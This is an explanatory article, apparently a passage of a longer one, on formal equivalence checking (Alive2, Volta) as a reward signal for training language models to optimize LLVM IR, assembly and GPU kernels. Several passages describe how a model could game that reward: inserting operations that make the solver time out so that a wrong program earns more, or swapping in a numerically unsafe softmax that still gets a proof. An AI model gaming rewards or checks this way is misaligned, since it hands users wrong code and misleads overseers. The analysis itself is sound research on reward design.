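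Fang and colleagues' reward gives nothing for either an unchanged copy of the code or a failed rewrite, so it encourages their model to attempt a faster version of every function. SuperCoder's reward gives a copy 1, so a failed rewrite scores lower than leaving the code alone. Encouraging so many attempts would be dangerous with weak tests, but a wrong edit is much less likely to get past a proof.

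| Result on the 4,386 test functions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Proved and different from the input | 16.4% | 88.3% |
| Proved copy of the input | 56.8% | 1.5% |
| Refuted | 4.2% | 5.4% |
| Invalid IR | 21.1% | 3.0% |
| Undecided | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The trained model's output is still wrong or unproved for about one function in ten, so the model needs Alive2 in use as well as during training. Fang and colleagues keep the original code whenever there is no proof. They also found a couple of test functions on which Alive2 was wrong, probably because of loops.

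#### How much faster?

With that fallback, the model's code had an average estimated speedup of 2.30×, compared with 2.39× for `instcombine`. These figures aren't comparable with SuperCoder's 1.46×, which is a measured gain over gcc -O3. Fang and colleagues started from unoptimized code and estimated running time by adding up a standard time for each instruction, without running the code.

The model beat `instcombine` on 20.1% of functions and did worse on 22.6%. Some of its wins came from removing unnecessary memory accesses or simplifying branches, which other LLVM passes already do. These wins show that the model learned optimizations beyond those in `instcombine`, but not that it would improve on the full -O3 pipeline.

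One of the model's losses to `instcombine` suggests that the reward led it to avoid risky changes. The function takes no input and always returns −159. `instcombine` reduces it to that constant, but the model left seven instructions that calculate −159 step by step. Fang and colleagues think that training discouraged the model from attempting arithmetic, which language models are poor at. Meta's 2023 model attempted a similar calculation and returned 1 instead of 165.

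### What should an undecided program earn?

In Taneja and colleagues' sample, an undecided verdict from Alive2's own unrolling gave almost no indication of whether a program was correct. The unrolling left 82 loops undecided. The later methods settled 51 of them, and 20 of those (39%) were wrong. Of the 43 loops that Alive2 had settled straight away, 17 (40%) were wrong.

Giving a fixed score to programs that the checker can neither prove correct nor refute causes problems, whatever the score. Suppose a model can make either of two edits. The small edit gives a 1.1× speedup and is correct 95% of the time, and the checker always proves or refutes it. The large edit gives a 2× speedup and is correct 80% of the time, but the checker settles only 30% of cases, at the same rate for correct and incorrect programs. As with SuperCoder, a proved program gets a score equal to its speedup and a refuted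 one gets 0.

| Score for an undecided program | Mean reward, small edit | Mean reward, large edit | Wrong share of accepted large edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, like a failure | 1.05 | 0.48 | 0% |
| 1, like a copy | 1.05 | 1.18 | 0% |
| Its speedup, if it passes tests that catch 90% of faults | 1.05 | 1.63 | 1.7% |
| Its speedup, always | 1.05 | 1.88 | 15% |

If undecided programs get no reward, training pushes the model towards the small edit, although the large one is usually correct and much faster. If they are rewarded for their full speedup, training favours the large edit, and 15% of the accepted programs are wrong. The model could then also learn to write code that the solver can't handle. Lopes and Regehr list floating-point operations, wide integer divisions and complex memory operations as common causes of timeouts, so adding one of these to a wrong program might increase its reward.

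Scoring an undecided program as a copy protects the user, who keeps the old program. But a correct large edit that the solver can't settle then scores no higher than a wrong one. Running tests on the undecided programs recovers most of the gain, but makes training depend on the tests again. I expect this to be the most practical choice for larger programs, as long as reports separate programs that were proved correct from those that were only tested.

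These numbers are invented, and the argument rests on reasoning rather than an experiment. Fang and colleagues gave undecided programs no credit for correctness and didn't train a second model under another rule. Their undecided rate stayed at 1.5%, but they had chosen functions for which Alive2 could already prove `instcombine`'s version correct, so the problem had little chance to appear.

Some related evidence comes from systems that use proofs as a filter. *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model that tries again when Alive2 rejects its code.

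According to *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization*, the checks encouraged conservative behavior, and the model didn't outperform Wyvern, a conventional optimizer for the same task. *Compiler-Runtime Co-operative Chain of Verification for LLM-Based Code Optimization* (2026) argues that limited verification in existing systems leaves useful optimizations unused. It proposes splitting the checking between the compiler and the running program. For instance, the running program can test whether two arrays overlap and use the original loop if they do.

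### Could a model judge equivalence itself?

A language model can give a verdict on any pair of programs, including those that a solver leaves undecided, but the verdict may be wrong. Fang and colleagues found that before training, their model couldn't reliably recognize invalid or incorrect IR. They trained it to predict Alive2's verdict on the code from its own first attempt. The reward was 1 if the model and Alive2 both accepted the code, between 0.5 and 1 if both rejected it (higher if the model's explanation resembled Alive2's error message), and 0 if they disagreed.

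This practice helped the model write correct code, and the final version no longer needed to write out a verdict. Alive2 determined the reward throughout. If the model's own judgment had determined it, training could have favored programs that the model wrongly judged correct.

A model can help with a proof without anyone having to trust the model. Many proofs about loops need an invariant, a fact that stays true in every round, such as "the total so far equals the sum of the first i numbers". A model can suggest an invariant and a solver can check it, so a bad suggestion wastes time but can't make a wrong program pass.

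### Assembly and GPU kernels

SuperCoder's programs are much harder to check than Fang and colleagues' functions. Wei and colleagues used tests because existing assembly checkers couldn't handle the programs' branches and loops. Alive2 works on IR, so it can't compare two pieces of assembly directly. *Translation Validation for LLVM’s AArch64 Backend*, by Berger, Briles and colleagues, addresses the step from IR to ARM assembly, but SuperCoder writes x86-64.

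Another option is to have the model rewrite IR and leave the assembly to the compiler. Fang and colleagues point out that a user can then fall back to the original IR when a proof fails. The model would lose control over details such as register choice, and long loops would still be a problem.

Checking has advanced further for some GPU kernels, the routines that run on graphics processors and do most of the computation in machine learning. In *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025) present Volta, which they describe as the first equivalence checker for such programs. Wei and Aiken, who worked on SuperCoder, also worked on Volta.

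Volta runs both kernels on symbols instead of numbers, which gives a formula for each output, and then checks whether the formulas are equal. One of its examples is softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. For two numbers, the simple version calculates the first share as

e<sup>x₁</sup> / (e<sup>x₁</sup> + e<sup>x₂</sup>).

A faster version used in language models subtracts the larger number, M, from both exponents:

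e<sup>x₁ − M</sup> / (e<sup>x₁ − M</sup> + e<sup>x₂ − M</sup>).

Multiplying the top and bottom by e<sup>M</sup> turns this into the simple version, so the two are equal for all real numbers.

A kernel's threads can run in many different orders, and a test tries only a few of them. Volta checks one order for data races, where one thread reads a value that another may be changing. Driscoll and colleagues proved that if that order has no race or deadlock, every other order gives the same result.

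Volta avoids the usual trouble with loops by requiring the number of threads, the size of the data and the outcome of every branch to be known in advance. Many machine-learning kernels meet these conditions, but contest programs that read n from their input don't. Comparing the formulas took less than three minutes for every kernel in the evaluation. At three minutes each, checking one candidate for each of SuperCoder's 7,872 training programs would take about 394 hours, or about a day with 16 checks running at once.

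The proofs treat numbers as exact, but GPUs round them and can overflow. If both inputs to softmax are 100, the simple version calculates e<sup>100</sup>, which is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number. It then divides infinity by infinity and returns an error value, while the version that subtracts M returns the correct answer, 0.5. Volta would accept a rewrite in either direction, so a model that replaced the safe version with the simple one could still earn a reward for a proved program, even though a test with large inputs would catch the error.
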